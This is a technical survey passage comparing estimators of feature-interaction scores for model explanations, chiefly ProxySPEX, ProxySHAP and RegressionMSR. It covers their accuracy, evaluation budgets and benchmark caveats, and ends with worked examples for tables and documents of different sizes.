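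ProxySPEX, the method of Butler and colleagues, has four steps:

1. Draw masks at random, keeping each feature with probability 1/2, and evaluate v on each.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the results. These are a series of small trees, each trained on the errors that the earlier ones leave. The inputs are n zeros and ones that mark the visible features.
3. Extract the Fourier coefficients of the trees and keep only the largest.
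4. Refit the kept coefficients by regression on the same evaluations, if this lowers the error in cross-validation.

### Hierarchy among interactions

The method relies on what Butler and colleagues call hierarchy, a pattern in which the subsets of a group with a large Fourier coefficient tend to have large coefficients too. They measure it with the direct subset rate. For each group with one of the K largest coefficients, they compute the share of its features that, when removed alone, leave a group that is also among the K. The rate is the average of these shares, with the empty group's share set to 1.

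In the paper's example, the four largest coefficients belong to ∅, {1}, {2} and {1,3}. ∅ scores 1. Removing the only feature from {1} or {2} leaves ∅, which is on the list, so both groups also score 1. Removing feature 3 from {1,3} leaves {1}, which is on the list, but removing feature 1 leaves {3}, which is not, so this group scores 1/2. The rate is the average of the four scores, (1 + 1 + 1 + 1/2)/4 = 7/8.

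Butler and colleagues measured the rate on 20 inputs each from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, and it stayed above 80% for all values of K. They also used a stricter measure, the share of groups whose subsets are all on the list. This share was also high but fell somewhat as K grew.

The coefficients came from SPEX, which was run until its R² exceeded 0.9. The result therefore describes only the interactions that SPEX can find, which at its usual settings involve at most five features. Single features also raise the rate, because each scores 1 whenever ∅ is on the list. A list of ∅, 79 single features and 20 pairs of other features would have a rate of 80% without any hierarchy among its interactions. A rate computed only over groups of two or more features would be more informative.

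There is still good reason to expect hierarchy, because a model that combines features by AND or OR will show it automatically. An AND written as a sum of parities has coefficients of equal size on every subset of its features. Statisticians have also long used hierarchy to narrow the search for interactions, and *CUBE* (2025) cites sparse regression models from 2010 onwards that impose it as a constraint.

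### Why greedy trees find such interactions

Training grows a tree greedily, choosing at each node the split that most reduces the squared error. Over all coalitions, a split on feature i separates the outputs where i is masked, which have mean F(∅) + F({i}), from those where i is visible, which have mean F(∅) − F({i}). This lowers the mean squared error by F({i})², so the first split depends only on the single-feature coefficients.

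Below that split, the state of feature i is fixed, so the parity of {i,j} becomes part of the effect of j. The coefficient of {j} is F({j}) + F({i,j}) on the masked side and F({j}) − F({i,j}) on the visible side. A pair can therefore influence training once the tree has split on one of its features.

The table shows the reduction in squared error for each possible split in the four-feature game.

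| Feature | First split | After a split on 2, with 2 visible | After a split on 2, with 2 masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9/16 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 25/16 | – | – |
| 3 | 25/16 | 25/4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Features 2 and 3 tie for the first split. If the tree splits on feature 2 first, it next splits on feature 3 where feature 2 is visible and on feature 1 where feature 2 is masked. Two more splits on feature 1 give a six-leaf tree whose output equals v on every coalition.

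Butler and colleagues cite a proof by Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian that greedy trees can learn "staircase" functions, such as x1 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3, where each x is +1 or −1. Each term adds one feature to the term before it, so the tree can always find a next split that lowers the error.

When the features in a parity have no effect in smaller subsets, a tree has nothing to guide its early splits toward them. For an XOR of two features, every first split has a true gain of zero, so sampling noise determines which feature the tree picks. Among 100 features, it picks one of the right two about 2% of the time, so with hundreds of trees some will find the pair. For a parity of five of the same 100 features, a branch must pick four of them by chance, with a probability of about one in 800,000, before the fifth shows a gain.

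Boosting also suits functions that are sums of separate interactions. Suppose v is the sum of ten ANDs, each of three different features. A single tree needs four leaves for one AND but 4^10, or about a million, for the sum, because it has to repeat the tests for each AND under every outcome of the others. Ten boosted trees, one for each AND, need 40 leaves in total. In a random forest, each tree is trained to fit the whole function. Forests did much worse than boosted trees in Butler and colleagues' simulations with hierarchical functions.

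### Faithfulness with fewer evaluations

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on four datasets.

| Dataset | Explained model | Features per input | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentiment | DistilBERT | 256–512 words | 20 |
| HotpotQA | Llama | 64–128 sentences | 50 |
| DROP | Llama | 256–512 words | 50 |
| MS-COCO, captioned images | CLIP | 60–85 image patches and words | 50 |

The paper's main text names two Llama models with 8 billion parameters, but its appendix names one with 3 billion, so it is unclear which were used.

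The budget was α · n · log2(n) masks, with α equal to 2, 4, 6 or 8, which gives between 6,915 and 27,660 evaluations for n = 400 features. The formula is a rule of thumb from sparse regression theory, based on the assumption that the number of important interactions grows in proportion to n. A regression on single features and pairs would have 80,201 unknowns for 400 features, about three times the largest budget.

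ProxySPEX had an R² on 1,000 new masks per input that was on average about 15% to 25% higher than that of a LASSO on single features. The gap widened as the number of evaluations grew, because the LASSO stopped improving once it had estimated the single-feature effects. ProxySPEX matched the faithfulness of SPEX with about a tenth of the evaluations on the sentiment and captioning tasks.

ProxySPEX cuts running time about threefold for DistilBERT and fivefold for CLIP, which is less than it cuts evaluations, because it also has to train the trees. It cross-validates 18 combinations of settings with five folds, which takes 90 training runs, some with 5,000 trees. With a larger model, evaluations take up more of the total time, so the saving in running time should come closer to tenfold.

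Like the SPEX experiments on long inputs, the comparison does not include a regression on pairs. Such a regression would have been easy to run on the captioned images, since 70 features give only 2,486 unknowns. Thies and colleagues later found that a linear proxy with interaction terms is competitive with trees and sometimes more accurate. Some of the advantage over the LASSO may therefore come from including interactions rather than from the trees.

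About 200 Fourier coefficients were enough to match the faithfulness of the full set on the sentiment and captioning tasks. Having so few coefficients also makes it practical to search for the features whose removal should change the output most. Butler and colleagues convert the coefficients to AND terms, represent each term by a yes-or-no variable, and solve the resulting integer program. Removing the features selected this way changed the output over 20% more than removing those selected by single-feature methods.

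### Attention heads and training images

Evaluations require much more computation in two other applications. In the first, the features are the 96 attention heads in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and 5,000 evaluations took about two and a half hours on one H100 GPU. Butler and colleagues used the proxy to choose which heads to keep. On 111 questions not used to choose the heads, the pruned model was more accurate than models pruned with a LASSO or with the best of 5,000 random subsets. Interactions between heads, especially within a layer, made up more of the proxy's variance in the final layers than in the first layers.

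In the second application, the features are the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which form 1.25 billion pairs. An earlier study had already trained 300,000 models on random halves of the images, so no new training was necessary. That number of models corresponds to α = 0.38, far below the values in the other experiments. The strongest pairs look plausible, and the redundant ones include near-duplicates, but the only evidence is visual inspection. Butler and colleagues also acknowledge that their rule for finding images that reinforce each other sometimes returns redundant ones.

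### When the proxy is wrong

To test the limits of the method, Butler and colleagues built functions from ten random groups of five features, with none of those groups' smaller subsets. Boosted trees fit these functions poorly, as expected, because they were unlikely to find such groups by chance. When the trees fit poorly, the scores describe the proxy rather than the model.

Even when the proxy fits well, individual scores can have large errors. With an R² of 0.9, the proxy's mean squared error is a tenth of the variance of v. As with tensor networks, the squared errors of all Banzhaf pair scores can add up to 16 times the mean squared error, or 1.6 times the variance. If all of that error fell on one pair, its score could be off by 1.26 standard deviations of the model's output.

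More evaluations improve the explanation only to the extent that they improve the proxy. ProxySPEX is not consistent, because it discards small coefficients even after evaluating every coalition.

### Adding back the residual

Interaction indices are linear in v. For any proxy f, each score of v is therefore the score of f plus the score of the residual v − f:

I(S) for v = I(S) for f + I(S) for v − f.

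With trees, we can compute the first term exactly. We can estimate the second by sampling, as in SHAP-IQ, using v(T) − f(T) in place of v(T). The method is consistent because evaluating every coalition makes the second term exact too, so the sum is the true score however bad the proxy is.

If we stop growing the tree for the four-feature game after two splits, it returns 5.5 when features 2 and 3 are both visible, and 0.5 otherwise. Feature 4 has no effect, so the table omits it.

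| Coalition | v | Proxy | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| {1} | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| {2} | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| {3} | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| {1,2} | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| {1,3} | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| {2,3} | 4 | 5.5 | −1.5 |
| {1,2,3} | 7 | 5.5 | 1.5 |

The proxy gives {1,2} a score of 0 because the proxy does not use feature 1. In the residual, the derivative of {1,2} is 0 when feature 3 is masked and 1.5 − 0.5 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 2 when it is visible, so the average is 1. Adding the proxy's score to this average gives 0 + 1 = 1, which is the correct score.

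Sampling the residual also gives a less noisy estimate than sampling v. When a Banzhaf pair score is estimated from B uniformly random masks, the variance of the estimate is (16 × mean squared output − squared score)/B. The mean squared output is 8.5 for v and 0.75 for the residual, so the variance for {1,2} falls from 135/B to 11/B.

### RegressionMSR

Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) developed this approach for single features in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* and called it RegressionMSR. They tested it on eight tabular datasets with a budget of 40 evaluations per feature. The table gives the squared error of the estimated Shapley values relative to their true size, averaged over the datasets.

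| Method | Mean relative squared error |
|---|---|
| RegressionMSR with trees | 0.00014 |
| Leverage-score sampling | 0.00046 |
| RegressionMSR with a linear proxy | 0.00054 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00088 |
| Permutation sampling | 0.00148 |

The tree version was more accurate than leverage-score sampling on seven of the eight datasets. For datasets with 30 or more features, the model being explained was a random forest, which may favour a tree proxy, but for the others it was a neural network. With few evaluations, the tree version does worse than KernelSHAP because the trees have too little data.

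A consistent estimator can still be biased at a limited budget. If we use the same evaluations to fit the trees and to estimate the residual, the measured residuals are too small because the trees have adapted to those masks. If the trees are deep enough to reproduce every sampled output, all the measured residuals are zero and the correction does nothing, even if the proxy is badly wrong on other masks.

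Witter and colleagues avoid this by cross-fitting. They divide the evaluations into ten parts, train ten proxies that each leave out a different part, estimate each proxy's residual on the part it left out, and average the ten results. They use every evaluation both to train proxies and to estimate residuals, but never both for the same proxy, so the estimate is unbiased. With tree proxies, cross-fitting was more accurate in 90 of 112 combinations of dataset and index, and the error without it was typically 1.8 times as large. Cross-fitting took about 3 to 10 times as long to run.

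### ProxySHAP

In May 2026, Thies and colleagues extended the approach to interactions of any order with ProxySHAP. They draw masks by size-uniform sampling without repeats, fit XGBoost trees to the outputs, and compute the trees' scores with the leaf formula. They can also add the estimated score of the residual.

ProxySHAP keeps all of the trees' interactions, whereas ProxySPEX discards some. The version of ProxySPEX in the comparison keeps only the largest Fourier coefficients, enough to make up 95% of the sum of all the squared coefficients. Raising this threshold brought its scores closer to those of ProxySHAP. On one dataset with 85 features, however, even a threshold of 99.9% removed over 48% of the coefficients and improved the scores only a little.

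ProxySHAP uses the same evaluations to fit the proxy and to compute the correction, so the residual depends on the masks. Thies and colleagues note that the variance theorem therefore does not strictly apply, because it assumes that the masks are independent of the function being sampled. When they split the evaluations into two separate sets instead, the scores were less accurate.

They take this as support for reusing evaluations, but the result may only show that training the proxy on fewer evaluations is harmful. Cross-fitting with ten parts trains each proxy on 90% of the evaluations and still uses all of them for the correction. Cross-fitting usually helped with single features, so it would be worth testing on interactions. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) splits the evaluations differently for a variant of the Shapley value, using at most a fifth for the proxy and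 the rest for the correction.

### When the correction helps

The correction removes the proxy's bias but adds sampling noise to every score. This tends to make the estimate worse for a group whose true score is zero, because a tree proxy usually gives that group a score of exactly zero. Two features that never occur on the same path have a proxy score of zero, but their corrected score is almost never zero.

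The next table shows how large the noise can be with 10,000 evaluations if no residual exceeds 0.1. The table uses the variance bound for independent samples, so it is only a guide to how ProxySHAP behaves.

| n | Group | B divided by n^(k−1) | Largest standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Pair | 333 | 0.009 |
| 30 | Triple | 11 | 0.027 |
| 100 | Pair | 100 | 0.015 |
| 100 | Triple | 1 | 0.076 |
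| 1,000 | Pair | 10 | 0.045 |
| 1,000 | Triple | 0.01 | 0.71 |

Thies and colleagues measured the effect on 32 datasets from TabArena, a benchmark for tabular data, with 30 explained inputs per dataset. For each input, they divided the error without the correction by the error with it. Their findings for the Shapley index were:

- For single features, the correction reliably reduced the error.
- For pairs, it helped on datasets with up to 90 features, provided the budget was large enough.
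- For triples, it increased the error on datasets with more than 30 features, even at large budgets.

They recommend the correction when n is below 30, or when B is far above n^(k−1). In medium-sized games, the correction helped only with more than 10,000 evaluations, which is over 100 times n^(k−1) for pairs among 90 features.

The limit of 30 features may partly reflect the choice of models. The explained model was TabPFN, a neural network for tabular data, for up to 25 features, and LightGBM, an ensemble of boosted trees, for 30 or more. A tree proxy can probably approximate LightGBM more closely, which leaves less bias to correct. But the correction also brought no improvement for CLIP, which is not a tree model. Explanations with the correction took about ten times as long to compute.

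The correction helped less for the Banzhaf index. With 35,000 evaluations, it stopped improving pair scores at about 35 features. Thies and colleagues attribute this to the factor 4^k in the variance bound, but for pairs among 30 or 100 features, the complete variance factor is smaller for Banzhaf than for Shapley. A more likely reason is that the proxy's own Banzhaf scores are more accurate than its Shapley scores, which leaves less error to correct.

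The correction also has to update every group after every evaluation. For 1,776 features, 10,000 evaluations and 10 nanoseconds per update, the updates take under three minutes for pairs but 26 hours for triples. Without the correction, the program only has to visit groups whose features occur together on a path.

### Tuning the proxy

Better trees reduce the bias without adding this noise. Thies and colleagues tuned XGBoost by trying 200 combinations of settings, each with five-fold cross-validation. This made the scores much more accurate, but it takes about 1,000 training runs for each explained input. Tuning needs no further evaluations of the model being explained, so it makes most sense when those evaluations take a lot of compute.

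For games with many features, the search often chose many shallow trees. Thies and colleagues based a fixed alternative to the defaults on this pattern.

| Setting | XGBoost default | Tuned default |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trees | 100 | 2,000 |
| Maximum depth | 6 | 3 |
| Learning rate | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Penalty on large leaf values | 1 | 5 |

At small and medium budgets, the tuned default was about as accurate as a full search. On datasets with more than 1,000 features, it was clearly better than the XGBoost default at every budget. On datasets with a moderate number of features, the XGBoost default caught up with the tuned default as the budget grew, and sometimes became more accurate. One likely reason is that a tree of depth 3 can't represent an interaction among more than three features, and a larger budget provides enough data to learn these larger interactions.

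The tuned default did not make ProxySPEX more accurate on the datasets with more than 1,000 features, and adding trees helped little in a separate test. ProxySPEX's truncation step may discard much of what the extra trees learn.

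## Which method works at a given input size and budget?

Butler and colleagues judge ProxySPEX mainly by how well its explanations predict the model's output on new masks, while Thies and colleagues judge ProxySHAP mainly by how close its scores are to the true ones. These measures can rank the same explanations differently, so we need to compare the measures before comparing the methods.

### Two measures of accuracy

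Relative mean squared error is the sum of the squared errors of the scores, divided by the sum of the squared true scores. Exact scores have an error of 0, and reporting zero for every group gives an error of 1. Computing relative mean squared error requires the true scores. Faithfulness, or R², requires only the model's outputs on new masks, so it can be computed for any model and any n.

The four-feature game shows how much the accuracy of single-feature scores as estimates of the Shapley values can differ from their accuracy as predictors of v. The table reports both for two sets of scores.

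| Scores | Relative squared error | R² over all masks |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values 5/3, 8/3, 8/3 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Banzhaf values 3/2, 5/2, 5/2, plus a constant of −3/2 | 0.005 | 0.68 |

The Shapley values are perfect by the first measure but predict v badly. Their predictions must equal 0 for the empty coalition and 7 for the full one, so they predict 4.3 for {1,2}, where the true output is 1. Most of the gap comes from fixing the constant at 0. If we subtract 7/4 from every prediction, R² rises to 0.67. The lack of a free constant may therefore partly explain SHAP's very low R² in the SPEX experiments.

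Published R² values are also hard to compare because papers define R² differently. Kang and colleagues divide the squared error by the variance of the outputs. Thies and colleagues, in their CLIP test, divide it by the sum of the squared outputs, which gives higher values. In the four-feature game, always predicting the mean output scores 0 by the first definition and 0.36 by the second.

Relative error also has a weakness, because a low value can hide a few bad scores. Suppose one of the 4,950 pairs among 100 features has a score of 1 and the rest have scores of 0. A relative error of 0.01 could mean an error of about 0.001 on every pair, or a false interaction of 0.1 on a single pair.

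Above 25 features, true scores are available only for trees, some graph neural networks and synthetic games.

### The shapiq benchmark

Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) present the open-source library *shapiq* and a benchmark for estimators. The benchmark has 100 games in 2,042 configurations, and each game combines an application, a dataset and a model. For games with up to 16 players, the benchmark stores the output for every coalition, so researchers can test a new estimator by looking up stored values instead of running the model.

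The players can be training examples or members of an ensemble instead of input features. If they are training examples, v(T) is the performance of a model trained on the examples in T. If they are ensemble members, v(T) is the performance of an ensemble of only the members in T.

Muschalik and colleagues ran all the library's estimators on Shapley values and on interactions up to orders two and three. They measured mean squared error and the share of the five largest scores that each estimator found. No method won everywhere:

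- Regression methods such as KernelSHAP-IQ were the most accurate for explaining single predictions, for explaining a model's uncertainty, and for unsupervised feature importance.
- Stratified sampling, meaning SVARM-IQ and its single-feature version SVARM, was the most accurate for valuing training data and for choosing ensemble members.
- Permutation sampling and SHAP-IQ were in the middle.

Muschalik and colleagues attribute the pattern to coalition size. A model's performance depends heavily on how many examples it was trained on, so coalitions within a stratum have similar outputs. They also found that large groups matter more in data valuation than in explanations of single predictions, and regression on small groups treats the effects of large groups as noise.

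An extreme case shows why these two explanations apply together. Suppose any single training example is enough, so that v is 0 for the empty coalition and 1 for every other. Then v depends only on coalition size, which is ideal for stratified sampling. But v is also an OR of all the examples, so every non-empty group has a non-zero Möbius coefficient, which is the worst case for a regression that includes only individual and pairwise terms.

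The 2024 rankings do not include four methods that the shapiq library has since added. SPEX arrived in version 1.3.0 in June 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of shapiq*, and the library's documentation now also lists ProxySPEX, RegressionMSR and ProxySHAP. The library's PyPI page points users with large inputs to ProxySPEX.

### Fifty-four datasets

Thies and colleagues compared ProxySHAP with permutation sampling, SHAP-IQ, SVARM-IQ, KernelSHAP-IQ and ProxySPEX on 54 datasets, with 30 explained inputs per dataset.

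| Explained model | Datasets | Features | Source of true scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 22 | 12–25 | enumeration |
| Image and language models | 6 | 14–25 | enumeration |
| Graph neural networks | 2 | 25 and 35 | GraphSHAP-IQ |
| XGBoost or LightGBM | 24 | 30–1,776 | leaf formula |

The ProxySHAP paper tests two kinds of proxy, boosted trees and a linear regression on groups of features, each with and without the residual correction. It reports that ProxySHAP had lower errors than the other methods across datasets and interaction orders, often by several orders of magnitude. The paper presents these results as error curves and maps of the best method at each budget, so it is hard to give a more precise difference for a given case.

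The winner maps show more mixed results than the paper's summary suggests. For pairwise Shapley interactions, KernelSHAP-IQ could beat both kinds of proxy at large budgets on datasets with roughly 30 features, including three with 33, 35 and 36. With more features, KernelSHAP-IQ needs too many evaluations, and the tree proxy won. For triples, the tree proxy won in almost every setting.

For Banzhaf interactions, the tree proxy was nearly always the best. One exception for pairs was a crime dataset with 101 features, where the linear proxy, a regression with 5,152 unknowns, could be more accurate. This supports the earlier suspicion that a plain regression on pairs can compete with the tree proxy at around 100 features.

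Three datasets have more than 1,000 features, and the model being explained is a LightGBM model in each case. On these datasets, ProxySHAP was faster and more accurate than ProxySPEX for pairwise interactions. KernelSHAP-IQ would have too many unknowns to fit at this size.

Thies and colleagues calculated running times for evaluations that take 0, 1, 10 or 100 milliseconds. ProxySHAP was clearly faster than ProxySPEX when evaluations took no time, but the difference shrank as evaluations became slower. At 100 milliseconds each, 10,000 evaluations take 17 minutes, so saving a few seconds on the fit hardly matters.

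All 54 datasets concern single predictions. The comparison therefore leaves open whether a proxy would beat SVARM-IQ at valuing training data.

### Explaining CLIP

Thies and colleagues explained two versions of CLIP, for which true scores are unavailable, on 200 captioned images from MS-COCO. Most inputs had about 60 to 72 features, and the budgets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 model calls. They estimated the faithful Banzhaf index for single features and pairs.

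The main measure was the area between the insertion and deletion curves. The insertion curve tracks the model's output as features are added in order of importance, and the deletion curve tracks it as they are removed in that order. A larger area means that the explanation ranks the features better, but it is weak evidence that individual interaction scores are accurate.

ProxySHAP without the correction gave a better trade-off between this measure and running time than FIxLIP's regression or ProxySPEX. ProxySPEX took about ten times as long as the other two. On a smaller set of 30 inputs, with 100 to 10,000 calls, ProxySHAP also needed fewer calls than ProxySPEX to reach a high R².

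The regression was at a disadvantage at the smallest budgets because with 72 features it has 2,629 unknowns, which 1,000 evaluations cannot determine. The main test also left out FIxLIP's most useful shortcut, which pairs every masked image with every masked caption. With the shortcut, the equivalent of 1,000 calls gives about 26,000 values of v for the larger of the two models and 279,000 for the smaller one. Thies and colleagues tested FIxLIP with the shortcut separately and found that ProxySHAP still helped at low budgets, especially for the larger model.

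### Reasons for caution

Developers of at least one competing method ran each of these comparisons. Four of the researchers behind ProxySHAP also worked on shapiq, and several of them developed KernelSHAP-IQ, so they probably ran that baseline competently. Another team developed ProxySPEX, so its treatment deserves more scrutiny. The shapiq version of ProxySPEX normally searches for good tree settings, but Thies and colleagues turned the search off and gave every tree-based method the same default XGBoost settings. This isolates the effect of how each method computes scores from the trees, but it may understate how well ProxySPEX performs as published. They did not include SPEX as a baseline.

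A second concern is that on 24 of the 54 datasets, a boosted-tree proxy is used to explain a boosted-tree model. With a single background row, a leaf of the explained model is reached when certain features are visible and certain others are masked, as in the leaf formula. Each explained tree therefore becomes a tree that takes masks as input, and v is a sum of such trees averaged over 50 background rows. A boosted-tree proxy is also a sum of trees that take masks as input, so it is well suited to fitting v.

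Thies and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias but say that ProxySHAP keeps its advantage on non-tree models. The 30 non-tree datasets support this claim for small inputs, but none has more than 35 features. Every tree dataset has at least 30 features, so a change in n almost always comes with a change in model type.

Two synthetic games, with 70 and 90 features, fill part of the gap. They consist of 30 AND terms of up to five features and 10 AND terms of up to ten. A tree can represent an AND term as a single path, so these games also suit a tree proxy. The best evidence for a neural network with more than 35 features comes from CLIP, but that test measures only faithfulness, so the accuracy of ProxySHAP's individual scores for large neural networks is unknown.

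KernelSHAP-IQ and the linear proxy won some of their comparisons on datasets where the explained model was itself a boosted-tree ensemble, which is evidence against a strong bias.

### Practical limits

The next table lists the largest inputs on which researchers have reported good results. The results for SHAP-IQ, SVARM-IQ, KernelSHAP-IQ and the Sparse Möbius Transform come from synthetic games.

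| Method | Needs | Guarantee | Evaluations | Other computation | Largest n | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | outputs | exact | 2^n | about n · 2^n steps | 25 | doubles with each feature |
| Leaf formula | tree structure | exact | none | one pass over the leaves per background row | 1,776 | works only for trees |
| GraphSHAP-IQ | graph network with linear output | exact | exponential in neighbourhood size | conversion of the coefficients | 35 | large neighbourhoods |
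| SHAP-IQ | outputs | unbiased, with variance bound | any budget | C(n,k) updates per evaluation | 30 | noise at higher orders |
| SVARM-IQ | outputs | unbiased after warm-up | any budget | C(n,k) updates, much memory | 20 | empty strata |
| KernelSHAP-IQ | outputs | convergence proved for pairs | several times the number of scores | B · n^(2k) | 40 | too many scores to fit |
| Sparse Möbius Transform | outputs on designed masks | recovery of sparse functions | about K · k · log(n) | polynomial in n | 1,000 | noise in large groups |
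| SPEX | outputs on designed masks | decoding of one bin only | 31,488 at n = 100 | slightly more than linear in n | about 1,000 | many small effects |
| ProxySPEX | outputs | none | 2 to 8 times n · log2(n) | up to 90 training runs | 512 | interactions without smaller effects |
| ProxySHAP | outputs | consistent only with correction | no fixed rule | one training run, more with correction | 1,776 | poorly fitting proxy |

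### Comparing budgets

Butler and colleagues found that ProxySPEX needs a tenth of the evaluations that SPEX needs to reach the same faithfulness. This ratio does not apply at the two methods' usual settings.

| n | Unknowns in a fit of pairs | 2 · n · log2(n) | 8 · n · log2(n) | SPEX with b = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5,051 | 1,329 | 5,315 | 31,488 |
| 512 | 131,329 | 9,216 | 36,864 | 39,168 |
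| 1,000 | 500,501 | 19,932 | 79,726 | 43,008 |

At 512 features, the largest ProxySPEX budget is 36,864 masks. For SPEX at its default settings, the SPEX paper's formula gives 34,560 masks and the exact count is 39,168, so the two methods take about the same number of evaluations. At 1,000 features, the largest ProxySPEX budget is nearly twice the SPEX default. ProxySPEX should give a more faithful explanation for the same number of masks, but it saves evaluations only if the user lowers the budget.

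At 512 features, a tenth of the SPEX default would be about 3,900 masks, or 0.85 · n · log2(n). The smallest budget in the main faithfulness comparison was 2 · n · log2(n), so a tenfold reduction in masks is an extrapolation for inputs of this length.

### A table with 15 columns

If the model is a tree ensemble, the leaf formula gives exact scores, so there is no reason to sample. For any other model with 15 features, enumeration is the best choice for explaining a few rows. Each row requires evaluating 32,768 coalitions, which takes 33 seconds at 1 millisecond each.

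Explaining 1,000 rows this way would take nine hours. KernelSHAP-IQ has 120 unknowns, one for each feature and each pair. In tests by Fumagalli and colleagues, it needed between 2 and 27 times as many evaluations as unknowns to reach a low error. Here that would be 240 to 3,240 evaluations per row, or 4 to 54 minutes for all the rows. ProxySHAP with the correction is also an option because there are fewer than 30 features.

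To choose between them, we can enumerate ten of the rows, which takes under six minutes, and measure each method's error on those rows at several budgets. This is more reliable than a published ranking because it uses the actual model and data.

The best method may be different if computing v(T) requires retraining the model on the chosen columns. At ten minutes per training run, the full table would take 228 days, while 500 runs would take three and a half days. If the retrained model's performance depends mainly on the number of columns, SVARM-IQ is a sensible first choice because it did well on similar games in the shapiq benchmark.

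### A document of 100 sentences

If a language model answers a question about a 100-sentence document and each evaluation takes 100 milliseconds, SPEX would take 52 minutes with its default settings. A budget of 8 · n · log2(n), or 5,315 random masks, would take nine minutes.

With this budget, ordinary regression on pairs is a bad idea because it has almost as many unknowns as evaluations. A LASSO on the same pairs and a tree proxy are both feasible, and they can share the same 5,315 evaluations, so fitting both requires no more runs of the model. Running the model on another 500 masks takes 50 seconds and shows which method predicts its output better.

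How we sample masks depends on what the scores are for. If we want to predict the model's output on random masks, or report Banzhaf interactions, it makes sense to keep each sentence with probability 1/2. For Shapley interactions, Thies and colleagues draw the coalition size uniformly, though another sampling scheme made no clear difference in the five games where they tested it. At this budget, the shallow trees in their tuned default should be a good starting point.

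The residual correction is probably not worth using with so few evaluations. The remaining time is better used to check the strongest pairs directly. Computing 100 derivatives for each of the top ten pairs takes at most 4,000 evaluations, or seven minutes.

If neither the LASSO nor the trees predict the new masks well, we can double the budget to about 10,000 evaluations, which take 17 minutes. Ordinary regression on pairs then also becomes a reasonable option.

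### A document of 1,000 words

A regression on all pairs is impractical when the features are words. SPEX takes 72 minutes at 100 milliseconds per evaluation. ProxySPEX takes between 33 minutes and 2.2 hours, depending on the budget.

There is little evidence for either method at this length. SPEX only narrowly beat Banzhaf values on the longest DROP passages, and the ProxySPEX tests stop at 512 words. ProxySHAP has results above 1,000 features, but only for LightGBM models, and a language model's response to masked words may be much harder for trees to fit.

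It is usually better to start with sentences as the features. The 1,000-word document has about 67 sentences of 15 words each, so a budget of 8 · n · log2(n) is 3,251 evaluations. We then split the three most important sentences into words and keep the other 64 whole, which gives 109 features and requires another 5,902 evaluations. The two steps take 15 minutes in total, about a ninth of the time for the largest ProxySPEX budget on all 1,000 words.

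This plan can find an interaction between two words in the chosen sentences, or between one of those words and another whole sentence, but not between individual words in two unsplit sentences. If the question is about such a pair, for example a name on the first page and a pronoun on the last, we can split those two sentences too, which adds only 28 features.
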